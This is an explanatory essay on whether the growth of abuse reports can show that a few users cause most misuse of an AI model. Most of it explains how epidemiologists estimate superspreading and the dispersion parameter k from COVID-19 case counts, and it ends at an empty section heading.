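# Can the growth of abuse reports show whether a few users cause most misuse of an AI model?

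## What it means for a few users to cause most misuse

Misuse of an AI model is any use that the law or the model's provider forbids, such as writing fraudulent messages or planning to break into a company's network. Providers learn about some of it from abuse reports, which are records of suspected misuse from users, employees or automatic scanners. If abuse reports double in a month, the right response depends on how many people are responsible for the increase. If a few dozen people cause most of the misuse, the provider can close their accounts without affecting anyone else. If tens of thousands of people each misuse the model occasionally, closing the few dozen busiest accounts barely reduces misuse. The provider then has to change the model for everyone, for instance by adding stricter filters that will also refuse some legitimate requests.

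A rising total does not settle which of these is going on. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Those totals fit a few very busy groups of attackers as well as they fit a crowd of new ones. (They are companies' reports of data breaches, many of which probably involved AI tools. They are not reports about any one model.)

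Epidemiologists call it superspreading when a small share of infected people causes most new infections. They have estimated the size of that share from case counts alone, without tracing who infected whom. The terms "a few", "users" and "most misuse" need definitions before anyone can ask whether abuse reports would support a similar estimate.

### Events, reports, accounts and actors

The numbers of misuse events, abuse reports, accounts and actors can change independently. A misuse event is one act of misuse, whether or not anyone notices it. An abuse report is a record of a suspected misuse event. An account is the login through which the provider sees the activity. An actor is the person or organisation using the account, who may have many accounts or share one with others.

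In Japan, the number of data breach reports can be much larger than the number of attacks behind them. On 13 November 2026, a single cyberattack on KARTE, a service of the company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Companies in Japan have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so one attack can add hundreds of reports or more to the regulator's total. The number of victims can also be inflated. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a figure about twice the country's population because it counts many people more than once.

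Report counts can overstate or understate how much an actor misuses an AI model. Suppose one actor sends a single fraudulent message to 500 people and 40 of them complain. Another actor privately uses the model 40 times to write malicious code, and nobody complains. A ranking by reports puts the first actor at the top and omits the second, who committed 40 times as many misuse events. The claim that a few users cause most misuse is therefore about actors and misuse events. Accounts and reports are stand-ins whose accuracy has to be tested.

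### Shares and denominators

Concentration means the share of events that comes from the most active few. It is usually shown with a Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of events against the cumulative share of actors, counting from the most active actor to the least. If everyone is equally active, the curve is a straight diagonal. The further it bows above the diagonal, the more concentrated the activity.

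A top-10-percent share is one point on this curve, and it can mislead because a different point may change which of two groups looks more concentrated. For example, one group of ten actors might cause 60, 15, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 misuse events, and another might cause 40, 40, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 100 events in each group. The top 10 percent (one actor) caused 60 percent of the events in the first group and 40 percent in the second, so the first looks more concentrated. But the top 20 percent caused 75 percent in the first group and 80 percent in the second, so by that measure the second looks more concentrated.

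*Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA* (Pozderac and Skinner, 2021) estimated that early in the American COVID-19 epidemic, the most infectious 5, 10 and 20 percent of cases caused 62, 81 and 96 percent of new infections, respectively. *Characterizing superspreading events and age-specific infectiousness* (Lau, Grenfell and colleagues, 2020) inferred who had infected whom in five counties in the US state of Georgia and found that the top 2 percent of cases directly caused about 20 percent of infections. These figures alone are not enough to tell how closely the two studies agree, because they cover different top percentages of cases.

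The choice of denominator can matter more than the percentage cutoff. Suppose that 1,000 of a model's million users misuse it, all equally often. Then 0.1 percent of users cause all of the misuse, which sounds extremely concentrated, but the top tenth of the misusers, 100 people, cause only a tenth of it. The small share of users involved is a reason to hesitate before putting new restrictions on all million, since 999,000 of them have done nothing wrong. But the provider could not solve the problem by removing a small core of misusers, because it would have to find all 1,000. The useful denominator for judging whether a few actors drive a rise in reports is the group of people who misuse the model, so "top 10 percent" below means the top 10 percent of that group unless otherwise stated.

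Reports can also look concentrated because there are few of them. If 1,000 actors produce 50 reports, at most 50 actors can have one, so at most 5 percent of the actors account for every report even if all 1,000 behave identically. Some of the concentration in any count comes from this kind of chance, and separating it from real differences between people takes a little probability theory.

### Superspreading and the dispersion parameter

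The variance of a set of numbers measures how widely they scatter, and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing a given number of events in a period when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the number of people someone infects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, they have a 14 percent chance of infecting nobody, a 27 percent chance of infecting one person, a 27 percent chance of infecting two, and just under a 2 percent chance of infecting six or more. The variance of a Poisson distribution always equals its mean, so here it is also two.

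So even a population of identical people produces unequal counts by chance. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) added real differences between people, in a two-stage model that has since become standard.

1. Each infected person has an individual infectiousness, the number of people he or she can be expected to infect. These values follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers, with mean m and a shape set by a number k.
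2. The number of people whom each person actually infects then follows a Poisson distribution around that individual value.

The gamma distribution has variance m²/k. Turned round, this defines the dispersion parameter: k is the square of the mean infectiousness divided by its variance. When k is large, everyone's infectiousness lies close to the mean. When k is well below 1, most people have an infectiousness near zero and a few have a very high one. (Lloyd-Smith and colleagues counted infections over a person's whole illness, while Pozderac and Skinner work with infections per day. If everyone stays infectious for the same number of days, k comes out the same, because both the squared mean and the variance grow by the same factor.)

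The counts that come out of the second stage follow what statisticians call a negative binomial distribution. Its variance is the sum of two parts, the Poisson luck (m) and the differences between people (m²/k):

variance = m + m²/k = m(1 + m/k)

With a mean of 2 and a very large k, the variance is 2, and 14 percent of infected people infect nobody. With the same mean and k = 0.1, the variance is 42, and the share who infect nobody is 74 percent.

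Epiverse-TRACE, a project that publishes software for analysing outbreaks, has calculated what the 2005 estimates imply for six diseases. The fourth column of the table gives the share of infections expected from the most infectious fifth of cases. The last column gives the smallest share of cases that accounts for 80 percent of the infections that actually occur, which depend partly on chance.

| Disease | Mean infections per case | k | Expected share from top 20% of cases | Share of cases behind 80% of actual infections |
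|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 1.63 | 0.16 | 88% | 13% |
| Smallpox | 3.19 | 0.37 | 71% | 24% |
| Mpox | 0.32 | 0.58 | 62% | 16% |
| Pneumonic plague | 1.32 | 1.37 | 47% | 34% |
| Hantavirus pulmonary syndrome | 0.70 | 1.66 | 45% | 30% |
| Ebola | 1.50 | 5.10 | 34% | 43% |

The fourth column falls steadily as k rises. The last column rises less steadily, and mpox is the clearest exception. Its k is higher than that of smallpox, so people with mpox differ less in infectiousness, yet a smaller share of them accounts for 80 percent of infections. This happens because the mean number of infections per case is low. When cases infect only a third of a person on average, most infect nobody, however infectious they are, and the few infections necessarily come from a few cases. Even if everyone were equally infectious and the mean were 1, Epiverse-TRACE calculates that 43 percent of cases would account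 for 80 percent of infections.

This matters for anyone who ranks accounts by last month's misuse. Suppose 1,000 actors have the same underlying tendency and each average one misuse event a month. By chance, about 264 of them will commit two or more in a given month, and those 264 will account for 63 percent of the events. A provider that removed them might expect misuse to fall by 63 percent, but it would fall by only 26 percent, because the people removed were no more prone to misuse than the rest. The provider needs to know the expected concentration, which k measures, and a table of past counts overstates it whenever the counts per actor are low.

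Epidemiologists use the same baseline of luck to decide who counts as a superspreader. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* (Taube, Miller and Drake, 2022) uses Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' definition, in which a superspreader is someone who infects more people than 99 percent of cases would if all were equally infectious. For a disease where each case infects about one other person on average, that means infecting more than four people. Taube and her co-authors found the largest proportion of superspreaders at intermediate values of k, rather than where transmission is most concentrated. This fits the theory, because when k is extremely small, a handful of people cause nearly all infections and hardly anyone else reaches the threshold.

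An infected person who infects nobody still counts as a case, and such cases are often the majority. Taube and her co-authors recalculated their statistics without the people who had no recorded onward infections, because some outbreak records may end too early. They expected this to raise k, making transmission look more even. Abuse records always leave out users with no suspected misuse, because a person enters them only after at least one suspected event. A top-10-percent share from such records is therefore not directly comparable with one for a disease.

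### Why an average cannot reveal concentration

If 100 infected people each infect two others, they cause 200 new infections. If 10 of them instead infect 20 people each and the other 90 infect nobody, the total is still 200, so the average growth is the same. But the variance in the number of people each person infects rises from zero to 36, and the share of infections caused by the top 10 percent rises from a tenth to all of them. Pozderac and Skinner make the general point that the two numbers usually used to describe an epidemic, its doubling time and the average number of infections per case, carry no information about how infections are distributed over individuals.

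The average number of misuse events per actor likewise doesn't show how evenly misuse is spread. Suppose 1,000 actors commit 10,000 misuse events in a month. Each might commit ten, or 100 of them might commit 91 each and the other 900 one each. If each actor's rate persists, removing the 100 most active would cut misuse by 10 percent in the first case and by 91 percent in the second. If every actor instead doubled his or her activity, the total would rise to 20,000 in both cases, and abuse reports would double too if each event were equally likely to produce one.

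Knowing k would help a lot to tell these cases apart, though it would not give the top share by itself. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives the rule of thumb that, for small values, k is roughly the fraction of infected people responsible for 80 percent of new infections. In the table, the rule fits SARS tolerably (0.16 against 13 percent) and smallpox poorly (0.37 against 24 percent). It also depends on the gamma distribution. If exactly 10 percent of people have an infectiousness of 20 and everyone else has none, then k is 4/36, or 0.11, and the top tenth cause all new infections. Kirkegaard and Sneppen (2021), in *Superspreading quantified from bursty epidemic trajectories*, found the same k of 0.11 for COVID-19 in Denmark, but they assumed a gamma distribution, under which the top tenth cause between 70 and 87 percent. (The range reflects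 the uncertainty in their k.) They note that a different distribution would change the figures. For a provider deciding whether to close accounts, either answer would support the same decision. At a k of 1 or 2, the choice of distribution could matter much more.

The two imaginary outbreaks do differ in how predictably they start. If each person infects two others, a town with three cases will have six new ones. If one person in ten is highly infectious, a town with three cases will most often have no new ones and occasionally 20 or more. Pozderac and Skinner estimated k from such differences in early growth between places.

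## How differences in early growth reveal unequal infectiousness

Differences in early growth between places should shrink as cases accumulate, because counties with hundreds of cases each have about the same proportion of highly infectious people. Pozderac and Skinner used this pattern to derive a formula for the variance in infectiousness between people, and applied it to daily case totals from American counties in early 2020.

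### From one person to a county

The formula applies the two-stage model of Lloyd-Smith and colleagues to a single day instead of a whole illness. An infected person's infectiousness, β, is now the number of people he or she can be expected to infect in a day, with mean μ and variance σ² across all infected people. For an infected person picked at random, the number of new infections in a day has mean μ, and

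variance = μ + σ²

As before, the first part comes from luck and the second from differences between people. The sum holds for any distribution of β, so this step doesn't require assuming a gamma distribution.

Now take a county that has counted I cases so far, and let ΔI be the number of new cases it counts the next day. If the I people infect others independently, their variances add up, and ΔI has a variance of I(μ + σ²). The growth rate is ΔI divided by I, and dividing a quantity by I divides its variance by I². That leaves

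Var(ΔI/I) = (μ + σ²)/I

Everything here except μ and σ² comes straight from the case counts, so the estimate takes four steps.

1. Collect all the days on which some county had exactly I cases, separately for each value of I.
2. Calculate the variance of ΔI/I within each of these groups.
3. Multiply each variance by its I. The answer should be about the same for every group, namely μ + σ².
4. Average the answers, work out μ from the overall growth in cases, and subtract it. What remains is σ².

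The comparison must be between counties with equal I, because case counts grow more erratically in a county with three cases than in one with 300, even if all the people in both are identical. Pooling the two would mix that effect with the effect of unequal infectiousness.

### The American estimate

Pozderac and Skinner used the case counts that Johns Hopkins University published for each county, and kept only the first 14 days after a county's first reported case. Over such a short period, behaviour had less time to change and hardly anyone was immune yet. People took 7 to 14 days to recover, so most of those counted since the start could still infect others. The variable I can therefore stand for both the total cases so far and the number of people now spreading the virus.

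Over a longer period, the formula needs a correction for immunity. If only a fraction s of the population is still susceptible, the mean infectiousness falls to sμ and its variance to s²σ². In a county of 50,000 people with 50 cases, s is 0.999, so the correction is negligible.

About 20 percent of counties were excluded because their running total of cases fell at some point. A running total can fall only if someone corrects an earlier entry, so these counties' records were treated as unreliable. The analysis also used only values of I with data from at least 250 counties. A few very fast starts contribute much of the variance, and a small group of counties could easily contain none of them or too many.

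They divided the total number of new cases by the sum of the daily case counts to get μ, which was 0.18 new infections per infected person per day. The variance of the growth rate multiplied by I was about 0.53. Subtracting 0.18 leaves 0.35 for σ², so the standard deviation σ is 0.59 per day, more than three times the mean. The dispersion parameter k, which is μ²/σ², is 0.096 (0.093 if calculated from the rounded figures). *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) also found a k of about 0.1, using a different method.

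A county with ten cases has an average of 1.8 new cases the next day, however infectiousness is distributed. If everyone were equally infectious, the variance of its growth rate would be 0.18/10, or 0.018. About 17 percent of such counties would then have no new cases the next day, and 1 percent would have six or more. With the estimated σ², the variance is 0.53/10, or 0.053, nearly three times as large. If infectiousness follows a gamma distribution, about 36 percent of these counties have no new cases and 7 percent have six or more. Among 250 such counties, about 18 would have six or more new cases, compared with two or three if everyone were equally infectious.

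### From a variance to a top-10-percent share

Pozderac and Skinner assumed that β follows a gamma distribution, whose mean μ and variance σ² determine the whole curve. This let them use μ and σ² to calculate the share of infections that the most infectious tenth cause.

The calculation starts from a threshold of infectiousness, β₀. The area under the curve above β₀ is the fraction of people who are more infectious than that; call it X. To find the share of new infections that these people cause, Y, each person has to count in proportion to his or her β. Weighting a gamma curve in this way produces another gamma curve, with k replaced by k + 1. So

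X = Q(k, t) and Y = Q(k + 1, t), where t = kβ₀/μ

Here Q(a, t) is the fraction of a standard gamma distribution with shape a that lies above t, and ordinary statistical software can calculate it. Varying the threshold from high to low traces the full Lorenz curve.

With k at 0.096, the most infectious tenth of infected people cause 81 percent of new infections. Their infectiousness is above about 0.47 per day, and each infects about 1.5 people a day on average. The least infectious 80 percent cause 4.5 percent of new infections, an average of about one per person every hundred days.

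Kremer, Torneri and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, compared the gamma distribution with several alternatives, including the lognormal, in which the logarithm of infectiousness follows a bell curve. Distributions with the same mean and variance gave noticeably different shares of infections caused by the most infectious 20 percent of cases, and the gap widened as infectiousness became more unequal. The team also fitted the distributions to contact-tracing records, which list how many people each case infected. The lognormal fitted better than the gamma for both 290 cases in Hong Kong and 84,965 in India. Switching to the lognormal raised the proportion of cases expected to cause 80 percent of infections from 29 to 33 percent in Hong Kong, and from 32 to 37 percent in India.

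The American estimate is more sensitive to the choice of curve because its k is so low. Under a lognormal curve with the same mean and variance, the top 10 percent would account for 61 percent of transmission rather than 81 percent, and the top 20 percent for 76 percent rather than 95.5 percent. Transmission is highly concentrated under either curve. The county data support the variance directly, but the 81 percent figure also depends on a curve taken from earlier work on other diseases.

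### Counties that differ in their average growth

A county can also grow quickly because it is crowded, or because the virus arrived before anyone took precautions. All of its cases then tend to infect more people than cases elsewhere do. Adding more cases doesn't average this difference away, as it would with differences between individuals. In their Appendix B, Pozderac and Skinner let the mean infectiousness vary from county to county and found that the formula gains one term:

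Var(ΔI/I) = variance of μ between counties + (μ + σ²)/I

where the μ on the right is now the average over counties. The added term is a constant that stays the same size however many cases a county has.

Ecologists divide the fluctuations of animal populations in the same way, into environmental variance, which comes from conditions that affect all the animals at once, and demographic variance, which comes from the fates of individual animals and is inversely proportional to the size of the herd. *Harvest and decimation affect genetic drift and the effective population size*, a study of wild reindeer, calculated the demographic part from survival and reproduction rates and subtracted it from the total to find the environmental part. Pozderac and Skinner had no such information about individuals, so they had to separate the two parts by how they change with I.

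They calculated the mean infectiousness in each county that had at least five cases. The variance between counties was 0.0068, a standard deviation of about 0.08 around the mean of 0.18. The table compares the constant 0.0068 with the part of the variance that shrinks.

| Cases so far (I) | Luck alone (0.18/I) | Luck and differences between people (0.53/I) | Constant as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
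| 1 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 11% |
| 78 | 0.0023 | 0.0068 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 87% |

The two parts of the variance are equal at about 78 cases. Differences in growth mostly reflect individuals and luck well below that number, and the counties themselves well above it. Anyone who applied the simple formula to large case counts would therefore mistake differences between places for differences between people. At 500 cases, multiplying the total variance by I would give 3.9 instead of 0.53. The method therefore needs early data from many places, and having many cases from a few places doesn't make up for lacking it.

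Allowing for the constant lowers σ² only from 0.35 to 0.33 and the ratio σ/μ from 3.2 to 3.1. The figure of 0.0068 may be wrong, however. Part of it must be due to chance, since a growth rate calculated from a few cases is imprecise, and this makes the differences between counties look larger than they are. But leaving out counties with fewer than five cases removes many of the slowest-growing ones, which makes the differences look smaller.

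Two other studies give a rough check. *Estimating and explaining the spread of COVID-19 at the county level* (Ives and Bozzuto, 2021) estimates early growth from deaths, which depend less than case counts on how much testing a county does. Across 160 counties and groups of counties, growth in daily deaths ranged from almost zero to 39 percent a day, in New York City. If growth rates were spread evenly over that range, their variance would be about 0.013. *Population density and basic reproductive number of COVID-19 across United States counties* (Sy, White and Nichols, 2021) uses case counts from 1,151 counties to estimate the average number of people each case infects. The middle half of the counties ranged from 1.35 to 2.11. With the paper's assumed average of 4.7 days between one infection and the next, that range corresponds to growth of roughly 7 to 20 percent a day. If the growth rates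 follow a bell curve, their variance is about 0.01.

Both figures are somewhat higher than 0.0068, so the two parts would be equal at between 40 and 55 cases instead of 78. At ten cases or fewer, the constant would still be by far the smaller part. But neither study covers small counties well. Sy and her co-authors left out counties with fewer than 25 cases at the end of the growth period, and Ives and Bozzuto merged counties with fewer than 100 deaths.

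Ives and Bozzuto could also explain 70 percent of the variation between counties from the date of the outbreak and the county's population size, population density and location. So an analyst could reduce the constant by comparing each county with similar ones before estimating σ².

Schmidt (2020), in *Inference under Superspreading*, did a simple version of this for Germany. Schmidt derived the same formula independently, using weeks instead of days, and compared counties only with others in the same state and month. This gave a k of about 0.25 for the first months of the epidemic. A fuller model that also accounted for government measures, weather and local news of infections gave about 0.47, which implies roughly half the variance between people at the same mean. The fuller model differs in other ways too, so these influences may not explain the whole gap. But k would be expected to rise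 if some of the apparent difference between people was really a difference between times and places.

### Why the variance fell too slowly

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the formula (μ + σ²)/I is a straight line with a slope of −1. When Pozderac and Skinner fitted the slope to the data, they got −0.74. At that slope, the variance falls by a factor of 5.5 between one case and ten, rather than the factor of 10 given by the formula. The variance multiplied by I, which should be constant, is then 1.8 times as large at ten cases as at one, so the estimate of σ² depends somewhat on which values of I the average includes.

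Differences between counties flatten the line in this way because the constant makes up more of the total as I grows. But 0.0068 seems too small to explain a slope of −0.74. A county that grows by 18 percent a day goes from one case to about ten in two weeks, so few values of I far above ten can have had the required 250 counties. Between 1 and 20 cases, a constant of 0.0068 changes the average slope only from −1 to about −0.93. A slope of −0.74 over that range would require a constant of about 0.035, five times the measured value.

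The differences between counties may therefore be larger than 0.0068, or something else may slow the fall, such as surges that affect several cases at once. Even a constant of 0.035 would make up only 6 percent of the variance at one case, but 40 percent at ten, so the evidence for unequal infectiousness is strongest where counts are lowest. Each value of I was weighted by its number of observations, which gives the most common counts the most influence. These are probably the low counts in an outbreak that starts from a single case in each county.

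Pozderac and Skinner go too far in Appendix B when they write that a 1/I trend can only come from variation in infectiousness between people. Variance from luck also shrinks as 1/I, which is why they have to subtract μ, and so does variance from anything else that affects each case separately. The trend does rule out influences shared by a whole county as the main source of variation. Schmidt points out that many standard epidemic models assume this shared kind of variation. They treat all the cases in a place as if they infected the same number of people, so the variance levels off as cases accumulate instead of continuing to fall. Data from German counties fitted the model with independent individuals.

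### Travel, delays and changes from day to day

People also infect others across county lines. In Appendix E, Pozderac and Skinner worked out what happens if the residents of M counties mix completely, so that a new infection is equally likely to appear in any of them. The variance of a single county's growth rate becomes

[μ + μ²(1 − 1/M) + σ²/M]/I

Mixing between counties makes infectiousness look less concentrated than it is, because the infections caused by one very infectious person scatter over several counties. With two counties, subtracting μ leaves 0.19 instead of 0.35, and an analyst unaware of the mixing would estimate k at 0.17. With ten counties, the estimate would be about 0.5. Mixing would have made the variance in the American data smaller, so it can't explain why the variance is large.

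If travel is uneven, so that some counties mostly receive infections and others mostly export them, cases grow faster in the receiving counties. According to the paper, this would produce differences in mean growth, and the differences it found were small. But the paper treats the inflow as a fixed fraction of the county's own case count, whereas early in an outbreak the number of infected visitors depends on how many cases there are elsewhere. Visitors who arrive at a steady average rate add a term to the variance that shrinks as 1/I², which makes the line's slope steeper than −1. The fitted line is shallower than that, which is weak evidence that such visitors did not dominate.

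Delays between infection and detection matter less. If everyone took the same number of days to develop symptoms, the whole case curve would simply move to a later date. When the delay varies from person to person, the infections that someone causes on one day enter the count over several days, which smooths out the jumps. In simulations for Appendix F, varying delays only lowered the variance. (For Appendix A, the authors had simulated 3,000 outbreaks without delays, and the variance matched the formula. That checks the algebra, but it can't show whether real outbreaks meet the assumptions.)

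Whether each person's infectiousness stays the same from day to day makes a bigger difference. Each person kept the same β throughout those simulations, but *Monitoring real-time transmission heterogeneity from incidence data* uses a model that redraws each person's infectiousness at each point in time, as might happen if it depended mostly on whether someone went to a crowded event that day. The formula for one day's growth is the same in both cases, so a single day's variance can't distinguish them. If β is fixed for a 14-day illness, k for the whole illness is the same as k for a day, about 0.096. If β is redrawn each day, high and low days largely cancel out, and k for the illness is 14 times as large, about 1.3. Under a gamma distribution, the top tenth of people then cause about 30 percent of infections over their whole illness instead of 81 percent. Isolating the people who were most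 infectious yesterday would therefore work well if β is fixed but do little if it is redrawn each day.

Appendix G of Pozderac and Skinner compares daily and whole-illness figures, assuming that β is fixed. For an illness of exactly 14 days, it gives a k of 0.093. This is slightly lower than 0.096 because the calculation includes luck in the variance, while Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' definition excludes it. When illnesses vary in length, with a mean of 13.4 days and a standard deviation of 5, Pozderac and Skinner describe the result as almost unchanged, but their formula gives a k of about 0.08. Transmission is slightly more concentrated in this case because people who stay infectious for longer infect more people in total.

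### The five assumptions

To read σ² from differences in growth, one has to assume the following.

1. New cases come from counted earlier cases in the same place. The formula divides new cases by I because it treats those I people as their source. If new cases have some other origin, the growth rate no longer measures anyone's infectiousness.

2. Each case draws its infectiousness independently from one distribution. Variances add up only if people's infectiousness is unrelated. If highly infectious people tend to infect others who are also highly infectious, perhaps because they share a crowded workplace, growth will vary more than the formula allows for, and the estimate of σ² will be too high.

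3. Places differ little otherwise. Some difference in average growth is tolerable, as long as the constant it adds is small compared with (μ + σ²)/I at the counts in use.

4. Behaviour is stable in the window. This is doubtful for many American counties. Ives and Bozzuto found that 35 percent of the local outbreaks they studied began after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and that later outbreaks grew more slowly. In Germany, Schmidt associated the first speeches in which officials asked people to change their behaviour with a 58 percent fall in transmission. If μ falls by that much halfway through the 14 days, counties with equal I but different dates have different average growth, which adds variance that has nothing to do with individuals.

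5. Detection does not itself create variation. Each infection must have its own separate chance of entering the count. Pozderac and Skinner argue that cases missed in this way make their σ² an underestimate. But if a laboratory finds ten old cases in a backlog and reports them together, the county's count jumps by ten although no one infected ten people that day.

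## How well the epidemic estimates hold up

Pozderac and Skinner's k of 0.096 is low compared with most estimates for COVID-19. Under a gamma distribution, the most infectious tenth of cases cause 81 percent of infections if k is 0.096, 48 percent if it is 0.41 and 38 percent if it is 0.70. Researchers studying other countries, later periods and other kinds of data have reported values of k across that whole range.

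### Daily counts in Denmark

Kirkegaard and Sneppen used daily new cases in each of Denmark's 98 municipalities from 26 February to 17 November 2020. Average infectiousness could not have stayed constant for that long, so they let it change slowly, in the same way across the country.

Instead of comparing variances, they calculated how probable each municipality's daily counts would be under different values of k, and looked for the values that made the whole record most probable. The calculation is manageable because negative binomial counts are easy to add up. Suppose that N people infect m others each on average, with dispersion parameter k, and that each new infection has a probability p of entering the count on a particular day. The number of these infections counted that day then follows a negative binomial distribution with mean pNm and dispersion parameter Nk, so

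variance = pNm + (pNm)²/(Nk)

For example, if 20 people each infect one other person on average, and each infection has a 10 percent chance of being counted on a given day, the expected count for that day is two. If everyone is equally infectious, the variance is also two, and the count is zero on 14 percent of days and six or more on 2 percent. If k is 0.1, the variance is four, and the count is zero on 25 percent of days and six or more on 6 percent.

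Each day's count also includes infections caused by people who tested positive on many different days. Kirkegaard and Sneppen weighted these using published estimates of the time between one infection and the next and of the delay before a positive test. To allow for infections across municipal borders, they treated a fraction of all infectious people as if they were spread over the country in proportion to population. The data showed only that this fraction was small, but its value hardly affected k. To correct for reduced testing at weekends, which lowers counts everywhere at once, they scaled the chance of detection to the number of tests each day.

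The resulting k was 0.11, with a 95 percent range of 0.08 to 0.18. That range leaves out some possible errors in the model. If people infect others mostly at single events rather than throughout their illness, k would be about 40 percent higher. The true k could also be lower because of cases that testing missed. Taking both problems to the extreme, Kirkegaard and Sneppen put k between 0.04 and 0.28. The top tenth of cases would cause 96 percent of infections if k were 0.04, and 56 percent if it were 0.28.

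They also ignored lasting differences in average infectiousness between municipalities. This could be a bigger problem in Denmark than in the American data, because the Copenhagen region had hundreds of cases a day, and differences between places outweigh differences between people at such high counts. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of municipalities did not significantly change k. But a random subset has much the same mix of cities and rural areas as the whole country, so this check could easily miss the problem. Analyzing only the smallest municipalities would be a better test.

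### Unusual events and unusual people

A low k can result from exceptionally infectious people or from exceptionally crowded events. If dozens of guests catch the virus at a wedding, one guest may have been highly infectious throughout the illness, or a guest of ordinary infectiousness may have spent one evening in a very crowded room. In the second case, limiting the size of weddings would help more than isolating that guest afterwards.

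Craddock, Spencer and Didelot (2025), in *A Bayesian Modelling Framework with Model Comparison for Epidemics with Super-Spreading*, tried to distinguish superspreading events from superspreading individuals by the order in which cases appear. An unusual event produces a spike on one day, while an unusually infectious person raises the counts for as long as they remain infectious. They fitted five models to daily counts: one without superspreading, two with superspreading events and two with superspreading individuals. In one model of each pair, infectiousness varies continuously, while in the other, events or people are either ordinary or exceptional.

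To test the procedure, they simulated 100 outbreaks from each model and calculated how probable each of the five models was, given the counts. The last three columns of the table give the average probability assigned to each type of explanation.

| Model behind the simulated counts | Correct model ranked first | No superspreading | Events | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superspreading | 99% | 94% | 4% | 3% |
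| Events, continuous | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Events, two types | 97% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Individuals, continuous | 67% | 9% | 12% | 78% |
| Individuals, two types | 63% | 19% | 2% | 79% |

The procedure almost never classified superspreading events as superspreading individuals, but it often failed to detect superspreading individuals. The infections they cause are scattered over many days, so they look more like ordinary growth. Estimates of k were also less reliable for the continuous model of individuals. Its 95 percent range contained the true value in only 84 percent of simulations, compared with 96 percent for the corresponding model of events. Real outbreaks are probably harder to classify than simulated ones, because both kinds of superspreading can happen at once and none of the five models allows for that.

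Craddock and her co-authors then analysed two COVID-19 outbreaks in New Zealand, one in the Southland district in March 2020, where a wedding led to a cluster of 87 infections, and one in part of Auckland in August 2021, after a church gathering. The two event models received all of the probability in both outbreaks. The continuous event model gave a k of 0.32 (95 percent range 0.11 to 0.57) for Southland and 0.41 (0.17 to 0.70) for Auckland. For SARS in Canada in 2003, where one traveller's return from Hong Kong led to 128 infections in a Toronto hospital, the models of individuals fitted best. These results make sense, but they are not a demanding test, because the team knew about the wedding in advance and expected the event models to fit best.

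Craddock and colleagues also note that their New Zealand estimates are close to a k of 0.29 from contact tracing, which they attribute to *Model-free estimation of COVID-19 transmission dynamics from a complete outbreak* (James, Plank and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's table of results, 0.29 is the value for just 20 people with few or no symptoms, and its range is 0.10 to 2.05. For adults under 65 with symptoms who caught the virus in New Zealand, k was 0.70 before the national lockdown and 0.41 during it. The wedding took place before the lockdown, but the Southland range includes 0.41 and not 0.70, so the estimates agree less closely than the comparison with 0.29 suggests.

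Household studies can more directly separate the effects of people from the effects of events, because the setting is similar for everyone and the number of contacts is known. *The effect of variation of individual infectiousness on SARS-CoV-2 transmission in households* pooled estimates from 14 such studies and found that the most infectious fifth of cases were at least 3.1 times as infectious as a typical case. This figure comes from a lognormal curve, which fitted much better than a gamma curve and implies a k of about 0.21. If everyone had the same number of contacts and infections were proportional to infectiousness, the most infectious tenth of cases would cause about half of all infections. So people seem to differ considerably in infectiousness even without crowded events, although the differences include how they behave at home as well as how much virus they shed.

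### Estimates from other kinds of data

In *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, Endo and colleagues compared imported and local cases in 43 countries on 27 February 2020. Seven of these countries had gone at least a week without a new case, and six of those seven had 11 imported cases in total and no local ones. If every case had the same expected number of infections, 2.5, the chance that none of the 11 would infect anyone would be about one in a trillion. With the same average but a k of 0.1, it would be about 3 percent. Italy, by contrast, had 121 local cases and three known imported ones.

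The team estimated a k of 0.1 (range 0.05 to 0.2), assuming each case infected 2.5 people on average. Outbreaks in the other 36 countries might still have been growing, so the team treated those case counts only as minimums. Quarantine could also explain why travellers infected so few people, but allowing for this raised k only slightly.

The American, Danish and international estimates are all about 0.1. But all three rely on differences between places, so unrecognised differences in local conditions or reporting could have lowered all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

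Other methods have often given higher values of k. He, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control*, estimated a k of 0.70 (0.59 to 0.98) from reconstructed chains of infection in China, and concluded that superspreading events did not cause most transmission. Li and Ayscue (2020), in *Using viral genomics to estimate undetected infections and extent of superspreading events*, combined case counts with family trees of the virus from 12 places in China, Europe and the United States, and estimated that 32 percent of cases caused 80 percent of transmission. Under a gamma distribution, this corresponds to a k of about 0.5 if the 32 percent refers to expected infections, and a higher k if it refers to actual infections. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* used groups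 of identical virus genomes from New Zealand and found a k of 0.63 (0.34 to 1.56).

Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall (2023), in *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic*, reviewed 28 studies and calculated a pooled k of 0.41, with a range of 0.23 to 0.60. The individual estimates ran from 0.04 to 2.97, and 26 of the 28 studies had average values below 1. Chance explains almost none of the disagreement between these studies, so 0.41 is an average over very different epidemics and methods, and an analyst can't assume it applies to any one place. An earlier review, *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19*, lists 45 estimates between 0.009 and 4.998.

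### Do case counts give a lower k than tracing?

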